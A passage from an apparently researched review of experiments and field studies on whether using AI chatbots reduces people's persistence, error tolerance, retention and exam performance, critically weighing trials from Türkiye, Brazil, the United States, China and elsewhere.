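In all three of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the people who had used AI solved fewer problems. Extra skipping can explain only about half of each gap. In the first experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 17 points lower, but its skip rate was only 9 points higher. The other 8 points came from wrong answers. The people who had used AI therefore gave up more often and also made more errors, by similar amounts.

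The evidence on skipping is also less consistent. In the second and largest experiment, the three-point difference in skip rates could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment it was statistically significant (d = 0.42), but skips were rare. After exclusions, the 85 people in the AI group skipped about 20 questions between them, and the 83 in the control group skipped two or three. When Liu and colleagues dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, which was still significantly higher than the control group's.

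### Practice, instructions and exclusions

Tiredness can't easily explain these results. The control group had already worked through 5 to 12 problems alone by the time of the test, so they had more reason to be tired or bored, yet they skipped less.

Lack of practice is a better alternative explanation. One of the three test problems in both fraction experiments, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among the practice problems. People in the control group had tried to work it out a few minutes earlier, while people with the chatbot may have only copied the answer, 11/20. The Bjorks' theory would predict worse scores for the chatbot group even if their patience hadn't changed. They may also have been right to skip some problems, since they had practiced less. This objection is weaker for the reading experiment because five questions can't teach anyone to read much better. They could still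 teach people the format, since every question asked how the second text related to the first.

The instructions also differed between the groups. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the AI. When the test began, people in the control group may already have had written work in front of them. In the reading experiment, only the control group's instructions also encouraged people to take their time. The first experiment's instructions contained no such advice, but that experiment produced the largest gaps, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

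But the first experiment's exclusions may also have kept weaker people in the AI group. It had no pretest of people's fraction skills. If researchers drop people who do badly on the practice problems, they remove the weakest people from the control group, but equally weak people with a chatbot get the right answers and stay in. The AI group would then do worse on the test even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

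The pretest in the second experiment largely deals with this, because everyone took it without help. Even so, the groups could have become unequal if weaker people found the practice too hard alone and left the study. Leaving is a more complete way of giving up than skipping a question, but the results don't include people who left. To check whether the groups had become unequal, Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems. Among them, the control group still solved more of the test (85%) than the AI group (78%). The AI group skipped 7% and the control group 5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The second experiment is therefore good evidence that people did worse without the AI, but not that they gave up sooner.

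Everyone knew they would receive a flat fee whether or not their answers were correct. This can't have caused the difference between the groups, since it applied to both. But people who skip a fraction problem when it doesn't affect their pay might work much harder on a tax return or an exam.

Finally, Liu and colleagues tested people straight after taking the assistant away. The whole reading experiment took about 13 minutes, so it shows at most a carry-over effect, and they acknowledge they don't know whether it would last for hours or days. They also warn that the effects of daily use over months or years may be "profound and difficult to reverse", but their experiments can't test this. Daily use might add to the effect, or people might get used to switching between working with AI and working alone.

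### Asking for answers or asking for hints

In the second experiment, skipping increased most among people who had used the AI to get answers. Their skip rate rose by 11 percentage points from pretest to test, compared with 6 points in the control group and 4 among people who had asked for hints. The people who had used the AI for answers also scored lower on the test than every other group, and lower than they had on the pretest.

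This would make sense if people give up sooner because they have stopped doing the work themselves. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may already have been less patient or less interested in fractions. The comparison with the control group was also of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

Measuring each person's change since the pretest removes some of these differences, but not all. The pretest problems had one step, such as 1/2 ÷ 1/4, while two of the three test problems required several steps. Suppose someone can manage one step but dreads longer calculations. That person would skip nothing in the pretest, ask the chatbot for answers when the problems got longer, and then skip the long problems in the test. They might have skipped just as many without the chatbot.

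### Two possible explanations

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which AI could make people less persistent. The first is by changing their sense of how long a task should take. Someone who normally solves a fraction problem in 90 seconds may find that slow when working unaided again after a chatbot has given them a dozen answers in five seconds each. Liu and colleagues compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to an improvement in their lives and stop enjoying it. The effect could also reinforce itself, because someone who finds unaided work more tiresome has more reason to use the chatbot next time.

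The second explanation is that people who get answers from a chatbot lose chances to discover what they can do. Someone who solves a problem after being stuck for two minutes learns that two minutes of confusion is no reason to stop, but they don't learn this if they ask the chatbot after ten seconds. If this explanation is right, persistence depends partly on how accurately people judge their own abilities.

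These explanations make different predictions. If people's sense of a normal task has shifted, unaided work should feel harder after using AI. If they lack self-knowledge, they should misjudge their ability. To give up sooner, they would have to underestimate it, because someone who overestimates their ability would probably keep trying for longer.

There is some evidence against the first prediction. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practice fractions with or without an AI and then take a test alone. People who had practiced with the AI did not report significantly more effort in the test than people who had practiced without it. (Their main finding was that feedback on how people were using the AI led them to request fewer complete answers and score higher on the test.)

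A smaller experiment, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), measured effort by students' reaction times and their own ratings. Twenty computer science students read six short programs, three with help from the chatbot Gemini and three without, and took a quiz without AI after each one. Every few seconds, a motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed, and the student pressed a button. People press more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. During the quizzes, students pressed about 7% more slowly if they had read the program with AI, but they didn't rate the work as more demanding.

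If their sense of a normal task had shifted, the students should have overestimated how hard the work was, but they seem to have underestimated it. One possible reason is that those who had relied on Gemini's explanation still had to work out parts of the program during the quiz, when they could see the code but not the chatbot. This is weak evidence about why Liu and colleagues' participants skipped problems, because the study had only 20 students and used a different kind of task.

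There is even less evidence about the second explanation. Fernandes and colleagues found that after people took a reasoning test with ChatGPT, their average estimate of how well they would do alone had barely changed. This suggests that their self-confidence hadn't fallen, at least within an hour. But if people lose confidence by missing many small successes, an hour may be too short to reveal it.

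### Boredom after working with AI

People may also give up because the next task seems dull. *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants did a common work task, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review, with or without AI, and then did a different task without it. Among those who had used AI, intrinsic motivation (interest in the work itself) fell by 11% on average and boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed about the same among people who worked without AI throughout.

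Wu and colleagues think this happens because AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often also the most interesting. People felt less in control of their work while they used AI. Their sense of control recovered when they went back to working alone, but their interest didn't, so a lost sense of control doesn't seem to explain why the second task bored them. The contrast between the two tasks might explain it, which would give some support to the idea that AI shifts people's expectations of work.

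However, a fall in motivation from one task to the next is hard to interpret. If using AI made the first task more enjoyable than usual, motivation could drop afterwards just by returning to normal. The drop was also in participants' ratings of their own feelings, and a bored person may still finish the job. News coverage made the result sound more lasting than it was. Braun (2025) wrote in the headline of *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that AI "makes employees bored with their jobs", but the experiments measured boredom with a single task that followed another.

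### A term of programming exercises

If AI help generally made people give up sooner, the effect should appear in a programming course, where students fail repeatedly before their code works. In *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (2025), Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues studied 257 first-semester students at a European university, who could attempt up to 141 optional exercises on a website that tested their code automatically. The compiler, which translates code for the computer, rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules and gives a terse message such as "; expected". For a random half of the students, GPT-4 then explained the message, how to fix the mistake and the rule behind it.

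The course had 14 modules, usually one a week. Students in the AI group received explanations in the first half of each module but not in the second. They therefore had to go back to working without the AI 14 times, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants did so once.

Zhou and colleagues distinguished useful persistence from "wheel spinning", in which a student keeps trying without making progress. They counted a student as wheel spinning on an exercise if the student made seven or more submissions without producing a working program. A student who changes brackets at random for an hour is persistent in one sense, but would be better off getting help or doing something else.

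While the explanations were available, the AI group's rate of wheel spinning was about 2.5 percentage points lower. They were also less likely to spend an unusually long time on an exercise, and their final scores were about 3 points higher out of 100. On the hardest exercises, their scores were about 6 points higher, but the reduction in wheel spinning could have been due to chance.

Once the explanations stopped, these differences disappeared, except that students in the AI group were less likely to spend an unusually long time on hard exercises. Zhou and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures, for all exercises and again for hard ones, so we would expect about one of the 16 results to look significant by chance.

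The result gives little sign that the explanations taught students to debug alone, but it is also evidence against a large loss of persistence. After the explanations stopped, the AI group solved 1.6 percentage points more of the exercises they attempted. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1.5 points fewer to about 5 points more. A fall as large as the 6 to 17 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments therefore looks unlikely here. The results are less reassuring about wheel spinning, which could have risen by up to about 5 points.

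### Why the results differ

The two groups of researchers studied different kinds of help. Liu and colleagues' assistant would solve a problem before the person had tried it. GPT-4's explanations appeared only after a student had submitted some code, and the student still had to correct it. Sometimes the correction took little thought. One explanation, for example, told the student to add a semicolon at the end of a particular line. But by then the student had done most of the exercise alone, with plenty of chances to get stuck and recover.

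The students also got much less help. They made 43,795 submissions, about 170 each, and earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite found compiler errors in fewer than 10% of submissions. If that was true here, the average student in the AI group saw fewer than 17 explanations in the whole term. A student who uses ChatGPT for homework could easily get that much help in one evening, so the trial can't show what happens to people who rely on AI for most of their work.

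A course also gives people different reasons to keep going. A programming student who skips the exercise on loops will need loops again the following week, while someone paid a flat fee to do fractions may never need them again. Also, if people's sense of what a normal task is like recovers after an hour or a night's sleep, an effect could appear right after they lose access to a chatbot but be gone by the time a student starts the second half of a module.

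Finally, the two teams measured different behaviour. Liu and colleagues counted people who skipped a problem, including those who never tried it. Zhou and colleagues measured how students did on exercises they had attempted, and all the exercises were optional. If losing the explanations made some students less willing to start an exercise, Zhou and colleagues' measures would not show it.

Other research hasn't settled the matter. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Pankiewicz and Baker in which students who had received AI feedback still solved exercises faster after the feedback stopped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their own students had too little programming experience to absorb the explanations in the same way. Answers on demand seem likely to reduce persistence more than explanations of errors do, but comparing two such different studies can't establish this.

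### Fear of failure and error tolerance

None of these studies measured error tolerance as a whole. Zhou and colleagues came closest, because every resubmission follows a visible failure, much like the retries that Tulis and Dresel counted. The skips in Liu and colleagues' study are weaker evidence of how people respond to mistakes, because someone can skip a problem before making one. Neither study tested whether people became more afraid of being wrong or less able to learn from their mistakes.

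One early study, *Self-Regulation, Self-Efficacy, and Fear of Failure Interactions with How Novices Use LLMs* (Margulieux, Prather and colleagues, 2024), tracked fear of failure in an introductory programming course at Towson University in the United States from January to May 2023. Fear of failure is closely related to the "error strain" that Rybowiak and colleagues measured. Students could use AI as they wished, and reported their use on six assignments. At the start and end of the term, they also filled in a questionnaire about feelings such as shame and helplessness when they fail. The table shows their average fear of failure on a scale from 1 to 5.

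| AI use during the term | Start of term | End of term |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.17 | 3.07 |
| Medium | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| High | 3.84 | 3.84 |

The heaviest users feared failure more than the others from the beginning, and their average level of fear was the same at the end. This suggests that fearful students turned to AI more, not that AI made them fearful. A single survey in May couldn't have distinguished between these explanations.

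Margulieux and colleagues also measured self-efficacy, or students' belief that they could succeed at programming. Heavy users started with less of it, but it rose during the term in every group. The average rose by 0.58 points among heavy users and 0.94 among light users, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise among heavy users is some evidence against the idea that people who use AI never find out what they are capable of, although growing confidence doesn't show that their self-knowledge became more accurate. Students' reports of how well they planned and monitored their work were unrelated to their AI use, unlike in Choudhuri and colleagues' much larger survey.

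The analysis covered only 40 students, so it could have missed a moderate change in fear. It also took place in the first months after ChatGPT became popular, when the tools made more mistakes. Some students reported getting code in the wrong programming language, and the students' ratings of AI's usefulness fell over the term. Students whose AI nearly always produces working code may encounter failure less often, and could become either more relaxed about it or less used to it.

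AI could also make mistakes easier to bear, since a student can make them with a chatbot without being embarrassed in front of a class. In interviews for *A mixed-methods study on the interplay between AI-assisted dynamic assessment, reading comprehension*, language learners described step-by-step help from ChatGPT as a safe way to fail and try again. One said they used to wait for someone to give them the answer but could now try on their own first. These learners were describing how they felt about an AI that gave them clues. Researchers would have to observe what the learners did after getting something wrong without it to find out whether they had become more tolerant of mistakes.

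## What do students retain when the AI is taken away?

Students who had used AI did worse on a later test without it in some trials and better in others. Turkish pupils who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored lower on an exam, while American undergraduates who used one to study an unfamiliar topic still knew more than their classmates a week later. The results seem to depend on whether the AI did the work that the test later required, and on how long students spent studying. However, few researchers have waited more than about a week before testing. Remembering less is also weak evidence that students have become worse at judging or checking their own work.

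### Mathematics practice in Türkiye

In the best-known trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high school pupils in Türkiye during four 90-minute sessions over a semester. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review, summarises the trial. One group practised with "GPT Base", a plain GPT-4 chatbot that would solve problems for them. Another used "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but withheld answers and gave teacher-designed hints. The control group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

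Pupils with the plain chatbot solved more practice problems but then scored 17% lower in the exam than the control group. Pupils with the tutor did about as well in the exam as the control group. Because the tutor withheld answers and also used teachers' hints, we can't tell from the trial which of these prevented the harm.

The 17% fall is relative, like a drop from 60 marks to 50. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the loss at 0.19 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average pupil in the chatbot group would score higher than about 42% of the control group, instead of 50%. Pupils took the exam soon after practising, so the result shows that they learned less but not how much they later forgot.

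Some pupils don't seem to have noticed the loss. According to Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, false confidence harmed the weakest pupils most. They had the most to gain from asking for help or practicing again, but had little reason to do either if they thought they understood the material.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer before testing. 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. Barcaui randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT and told the other half to use only sources such as textbooks, course notes and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited them all to a session without saying what it was for, and gave them a test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the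 other group 68.5% (d = 0.68).

Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. The ChatGPT group lost 17 students and the other group lost 18, but different kinds of student may have dropped out of each. Dropout alone could explain the result only if the missing ChatGPT users would have scored about 2.7 points higher on a ten-point scale than the missing students from the other group. That difference would be more than twice the gap Barcaui found, and in the opposite direction, so dropout probably changed the size of the gap rather than creating it.

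A bigger problem is that the ChatGPT users reported studying for only 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points to 0.65. If the adjustment is right, ChatGPT lowered scores by more than the reduced study time explains.

But the figures on study time are inconsistent. Barcaui reports a t statistic, which measures how large a difference is relative to chance variation, of 4.9, while the averages and spreads in the paper imply about 11. The adjustment should also have lowered one group's average by about as much as it raised the other's, since the groups were nearly equal in size, but it lowered one by 0.35 points and raised the other by 0.10. These inconsistencies make it hard to say how much of the loss came from studying less.

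Barcaui also concludes that ChatGPT users forgot faster, but nobody tested the students when they finished preparing. The paper's graph of forgetting starts both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT users may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate. The test also covered all the topics, although each student had prepared a talk on only one, so it partly measured what they picked up from other people's talks.

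### A knowledge test one week later

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Whether they could use AI depended on their randomly assigned computer lab. Those who could had a ChatGPT account (GPT-4o) open on their computers, and about two-thirds of them used it. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and 204 of the students returned about a week later for another.

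| | AI forbidden | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | 56.3% | 63.0% |
| Test one week later | 49.5% | 54.6% |

The AI group's advantage was about 0.27 standard deviations on both tests. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain about a third of the gain on the first test, because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during it. The students also wrote a second essay a week later without AI. Those who had used AI in the first session wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question, although the difference in overall quality could have been due to chance.

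The two groups studied for about the same time, but the AI group spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. In the first session, the chatbot mainly reduced their work on the essay, which left more time to learn the facts and concepts on the tests.

Contractor and Reyes also used chat logs to separate students who mostly asked ChatGPT for explanations from those who mostly had it write for them. The second group's essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's while they had ChatGPT, but only 0.02 better a week later. Students who had asked for explanations kept more of their advantage on the knowledge test. But they chose how to use the chatbot, so they may have been more interested in the topic to begin with.

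This trial and Barcaui's may not conflict. In the 35-minute session, students who could use AI improved on their pre-study scores by about 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for the others, so they learned roughly a quarter more in the same time. But Barcaui's ChatGPT users studied for 45% less time. If learning grows in proportion to time, a student who learns a quarter more per hour but studies for 45% less time learns about 30% less overall. Contractor and Reyes accept that their result doesn't show students will learn more overall, because outside a laboratory many use AI to finish sooner.

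### Tutors and explanations of errors

Trials of more limited kinds of help have found little harm. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students in a college physics course learned more with an AI tutor than with active learning in class. As Contractor and Reyes point out, such trials compare AI with another teaching method, so they don't measure how much AI adds to a student's own study.

Pankiewicz and Baker (2025) gave some students in an introductory programming course GPT-4o explanations when the compiler rejected their code. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 248 students at a European university. Nobody had the explanations on the final test. Students who had received them earlier finished in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the control group, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.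 The students who received the explanations also reported less confusion and frustration after errors while they had them.

The first and final tests were two months apart, but students didn't necessarily go those two months without AI. The result therefore shows that they could work quickly without the explanations, but not that the benefit lasted for two months. It is more encouraging than the result of Zhou and colleagues' similar trial, in which nearly all the benefits disappeared when the explanations stopped.

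A much larger trial found neither harm nor benefit overall. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 who practiced mathematics online, some with an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. According to Walker and colleagues, pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and completed fewer questions than those without it, but did about as well on a delayed test. The tutor may have made up for this by helping them learn more from each question.

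### What separates the harmful cases

The table compares the main trials. It shows how each group did without AI, relative to students who had not had that help.

| Trial | What the AI did | When the test took place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Solved practice problems on request | After practice | 17% lower |
| Barcaui | Helped prepare a talk, in about half the time | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |
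| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Gave hints and withheld answers | After practice | About the same |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Gave hints and explanations | After a delay | About the same |
| Pankiewicz and Baker | Explained error messages | At the end of a two-month trial | Similar scores, faster work |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explained topics and helped write an essay, in the same time | One week later | 5 percentage points higher |

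One explanation is that AI harms learning when it does the work that the test later requires. Pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study had to solve problems on the exam, which the plain chatbot had been doing for them. Contractor and Reyes's students mainly saved time on writing, but their test covered facts and concepts. This fits the Bjorks' view that people learn from producing answers themselves. It may also explain a trial cited by Contractor and Reyes, in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library did worse on a test without it.

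The type of chatbot explains the differences less well. Contractor and Reyes's students had the same kind of plain chatbot as the pupils in Türkiye who did worse. In a trial by Fischer and colleagues (2025) with 334 German university students, those who could immediately use a chatbot based on their course material scored higher than those who had to wait ten minutes. So holding back help isn't always better, particularly when students use it to understand a text.

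Comparing separate trials is risky, however, because they also differed in subject, students' ages and what students stood to gain. Contractor and Reyes entered their students in a lottery that rewarded correct answers, whereas Barcaui's students didn't know a test was coming. Comparing Bastani and colleagues' two chatbots gives stronger evidence, since pupils practiced the same subject and took an exam under the same conditions.

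### Reviews and meta-analyses

The Stanford review by Walker and colleagues, published in November 2026, covers 42 studies of students using AI, most of them randomised trials. Its summaries describe only five that clearly tested students again after a delay, including the trials by Barcaui, by Contractor and Reyes, and by Oreopoulos and colleagues.

The other two studies were small. Heldreth and colleagues (2026) taught neuroscience to 58 American high school students, and those who used an interactive AI textbook did better three to seven days later than those who used an ordinary digital one. Gardella and colleagues (2026) had 22 programmers complete tasks with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot or with a human partner. When the programmers repeated the tasks alone about a week later, their performance fell further if they had worked with Copilot.

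Two more studies in the review measured retention, but the summaries don't say how long the delay was before testing. Among the studies with a stated delay, only Barcaui's had one longer than about a week. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI can produce long-term learning gains. There is just as little evidence about long-term losses.

Contractor and Reyes restricted their meta-analysis to experiments that tested people without AI. They compared their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments, and the average gain from AI was 0.18 standard deviations. Only two of the 13 measured retention, one after 24 hours and the other after a week, and both found a gain of 0.41.

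Other recent meta-analyses report small average gains, or gains too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants. The average effect was a gain of 0.14, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. In seven of the studies, students took the final test without AI. In the other three, the AI group could still use it, so their scores reflected both what they knew and what the AI could do. Whether the test allowed AI explained more of the variation in results than any other factor. In mathematics, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) pooled 15 studies and found an average gain of 0.31.

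Some meta-analyses report larger benefits, but these are harder to trust. *The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes* pools 68 studies and reports an average gain of 0.45, with a confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.47. That range looks too narrow for studies whose results varied so much. The gains were also larger in short studies with few students, which could mean that small studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

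*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes how Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 such meta-analyses and found references to papers that don't exist and comparisons that could not show what AI added. In one study, nursing students who had three extra hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no extra sessions, but the extra teaching could have produced that gain without any AI. In another, students reported feeling less anxious after talking to a chatbot, which is not a measure of learning.

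Lawson and colleagues, in *Color Me Confounded*, reviewed the studies behind two positive meta-analyses of ChatGPT. In comparisons that favoured ChatGPT, the groups often differed in other aspects of their teaching too. A journal has since retracted one of those meta-analyses, according to NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. Bartoš and colleagues, in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, combined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong signs of severe publication bias, in which positive results are more likely to be published.

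These criticisms don't show that AI harms learning, and some careful readers of the research have become more hopeful. In January 2026, the economist David Deming could find only a few high-quality studies, which showed harm when students used AI without guidance or restrictions. In November, after reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, he saw "some cause for optimism" (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*).

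### Memory and metacognition

A student can remember less without being worse at managing their own learning. The students in Barcaui's study had to give a ten-minute talk and weren't told that a test would follow. A student who saw that ChatGPT could help them prepare in three hours, and spent the time they saved on another course, may have planned well for the talk and still done badly on the test.

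Students can also learn more without a change in metacognition. In a trial by Kao and colleagues (2025), which Walker and colleagues summarise, 90 Taiwanese pupils completed inquiry activities with ChatGPT's Study Mode, with feedback from classmates or with neither. Study Mode asks questions to guide pupils towards an answer. Pupils who used it scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking, but the groups didn't differ significantly in metacognitive self-regulation, which is how well pupils managed their own learning.

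A few trials asked students to judge their own learning, and some found signs that they misjudged it. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 pupils in England study two texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. Pupils who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, yet pupils preferred it and thought it more helpful. According to Microsoft's review, experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2025) found that students who learned Python programming with a chatbot overrated their skills. Both results resemble the illusion of fluency that rereading creates.

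Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that using AI did not, on average, make students overestimate what they could do alone. Straight after studying, students who had been allowed to use AI rated their knowledge about the same as those who had not, even though they knew slightly more. After the test a week later, both groups guessed that they had got about 37% of the questions right, but the actual average was 51%.

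The students also estimated how much AI had affected their scores, or would have affected them if they had been allowed to use it. Students in the AI group guessed a gain of 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 5.1, while the others guessed 25.2. Experience with AI seems to have made these students' beliefs more accurate, whereas Yu and colleagues found that a little experience did not correct people's mistaken belief that a chatbot would save them time. The results may differ because Contractor and Reyes's students had just taken a test without AI, which showed them how much they still knew.

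Barcaui ran the trial with the longest delay but didn't ask students to estimate their scores, so it provides no such evidence. Barcaui only hypothesizes that students may acquire "borrowed competence", in which an AI's vocabulary and structure make them feel they have mastered a subject, and leaves the idea for future research.

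## What happens over months and years of ordinary use?

Pupils in one Chinese county scored about 20% lower on monthly exams within six months of starting to use AI. They chose which chatbots to use and how, so this is better evidence about ordinary use than an experiment that gives people a chatbot for an hour. But the drop is so large that some of it may have other causes, and records from an Israeli university suggest a much smaller one. Researchers have followed self-questioning, error detection and persistence far less closely. A few have surveyed people repeatedly over months, but they relied mostly on self-reports.

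### Exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in central China, about 90% of the secondary pupils in their county. Hardly any used AI in September 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025, mostly Chinese tools such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of marks for homework and closed-book exams. It also recorded how long pupils took between opening a homework assignment and handing it in. Only the 8,466 pupils in grades 9 and 12 had three years of records, because the bureau's data covered only each pupil's current school.

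Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change instead of comparing their scores at one time. Suppose some pupils start using AI in March and others never do. The table shows made-up exam averages for the two groups.

| | Before March | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI | 102 | 80 | −22 |
| Never used AI | 100 | 97 | −3 |

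The pupils who never used AI lost 3 points, perhaps because the later exam was harder. Subtracting that from the AI users' 22-point loss gives an estimated effect of −19 points. This method also removes the AI users' 2-point lead at the start. But the estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. If the AI users had been losing interest in school and would have dropped 8 points anyway, the true effect would be −14.

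To check this assumption, Strömberg and colleagues compared future AI users with pupils who never used AI, over the ten months before the users started. The two groups' exam marks, homework marks and homework times were almost identical and moved in parallel. They diverged sharply after the users started. The table shows the results six to ten months later.

| Measure | Result of starting to use AI |
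|---|---|
| Homework marks | Up 18% |
| Time per homework assignment | Down from 64 minutes to about 45 |
| Monthly exam marks | Down 20% |

A 20% fall would lower a mark of 70 to 56. Exam marks fell gradually for about six months and then levelled off, perhaps because pupils needed time to learn how to do their homework with AI. Marks fell most in politics and geography, and least in Chinese. They fell by about 5% among pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week, and by about 30% among those who reported using it for five hours or more. We would expect this pattern if AI caused the fall, but pupils who were losing interest in school might also have used AI more.

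The loss shrank over the years. Pupils who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023, but only about 16% behind in June 2025. The loss shrank in much the same way among pupils who had all started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI doesn't explain the trend. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers adapted. The early starters' results are also evidence against the idea that pupils get steadily worse at learning new material the longer they use AI.

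### Entrance exams

Chinese pupils take entrance exams for high school at the end of grade 9 and for university at the end of grade 12. In June 2025, AI users scored about 7% lower on average on both. On their ordinary exams that month, they scored 14% lower in grade 9 and 11% lower in grade 12.

The paper's abstract gives much larger losses, 24% for the high school exam and 18% for the university exam, but only for pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier. The entrance exams cover several years of work. A pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of that work without it, while one who started in early 2023 had used AI for much more of it. The loss on entrance exams can therefore grow for two years even if AI does no more harm in the second year than in the first.

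The evidence on entrance exams is also weaker. Each entrance exam is taken only once, so Strömberg and colleagues used pupils' last monthly exam before starting AI as the "before" score. They therefore couldn't check whether users' and non-users' entrance exam results had been moving in parallel. They reply that future users and pupils who never used AI had done about equally well on the high school exam in 2022. When they adjusted for earlier marks instead of using difference-in-differences, they found a similar average loss of 5% to 6%.

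They also point out that scores suffered most in the same subjects on both the monthly and entrance exams, and argue that another cause would be unlikely to produce this pattern. This argument is less convincing, because a pupil who lost interest in geography for any reason would probably do worse on both geography exams.

Pupils who started two years before June 2025 were also unusual. AI use in the county was still low throughout 2023, and China had banned ChatGPT, though some pupils got around the ban. Pupils with high marks tended to start earlier and also lost more on monthly exams (24% for the top third, against 16% for the bottom third). The many pupils who started later may therefore lose less than the largest entrance exam losses suggest.

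### Homework that pupils no longer do

Before using AI, pupils almost always took at least 50 minutes to finish a homework assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than that. They got high marks for homework and very low marks on exams, which suggests that AI was doing much of their homework for them.

AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time, and better on homework. These AI users hadn't been especially strong pupils before. So AI may do little harm to pupils who still work through their assignments.

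But Strömberg and colleagues never saw what pupils asked their chatbots, and inferred from homework times that the pupils were outsourcing their work. They also didn't choose which pupils kept working for as long as before, and those who did may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn from AI. The researchers accept that forcing the others to spend longer on homework might not restore their learning.

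Lost homework time can't easily explain the whole fall in exam marks either. Pupils saved two to three hours a week, only about 5% to 6% of their study time, yet their marks fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually valuable because it makes pupils practice recalling what they have learned, as in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments. Pupils who skip that practice may also learn less from the next lesson. They may also be using AI for other schoolwork that the bureau doesn't record.

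### Could the loss really be so large?

The 20% fall in monthly exam marks equals 1.4 standard deviations, which means the average AI user would score lower than about 92% of the pupils who didn't use AI. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's Human Capital Project, calls the effect extraordinarily large in the Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. He compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

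Strömberg and colleagues reply that the figure is inflated because they averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects. A pupil's good and bad subjects partly cancel out, so averages differ less between pupils than single-subject marks do, and the same fall in marks looks larger in standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations.

They also note that the fall is close to the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found among pupils in Türkiye. But that 17% was only 0.19 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in mathematics, so the two results are similar only in percentage terms. A larger effect is plausible in China, where pupils had used AI for at least six months rather than a few practice sessions.

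Another weakness is that the dates when pupils started using AI come from a single survey in June 2025, more than two years after some of them had started. Their teachers told them to look up when they had registered, but nobody checked that they did. Strömberg and colleagues answer that if the reported dates were too late, pupils' marks would have started falling before those dates, and the marks didn't. Dates that were too early could explain why the loss appeared gradually, but not how large it became.

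These replies don't deal with every mistake. A pupil who can't remember when they started using AI might guess it was around the time their marks began to fall. The fall would then appear to follow the start of AI use even if something else had caused it. This would be less of a problem for pupils who actually looked up the date.

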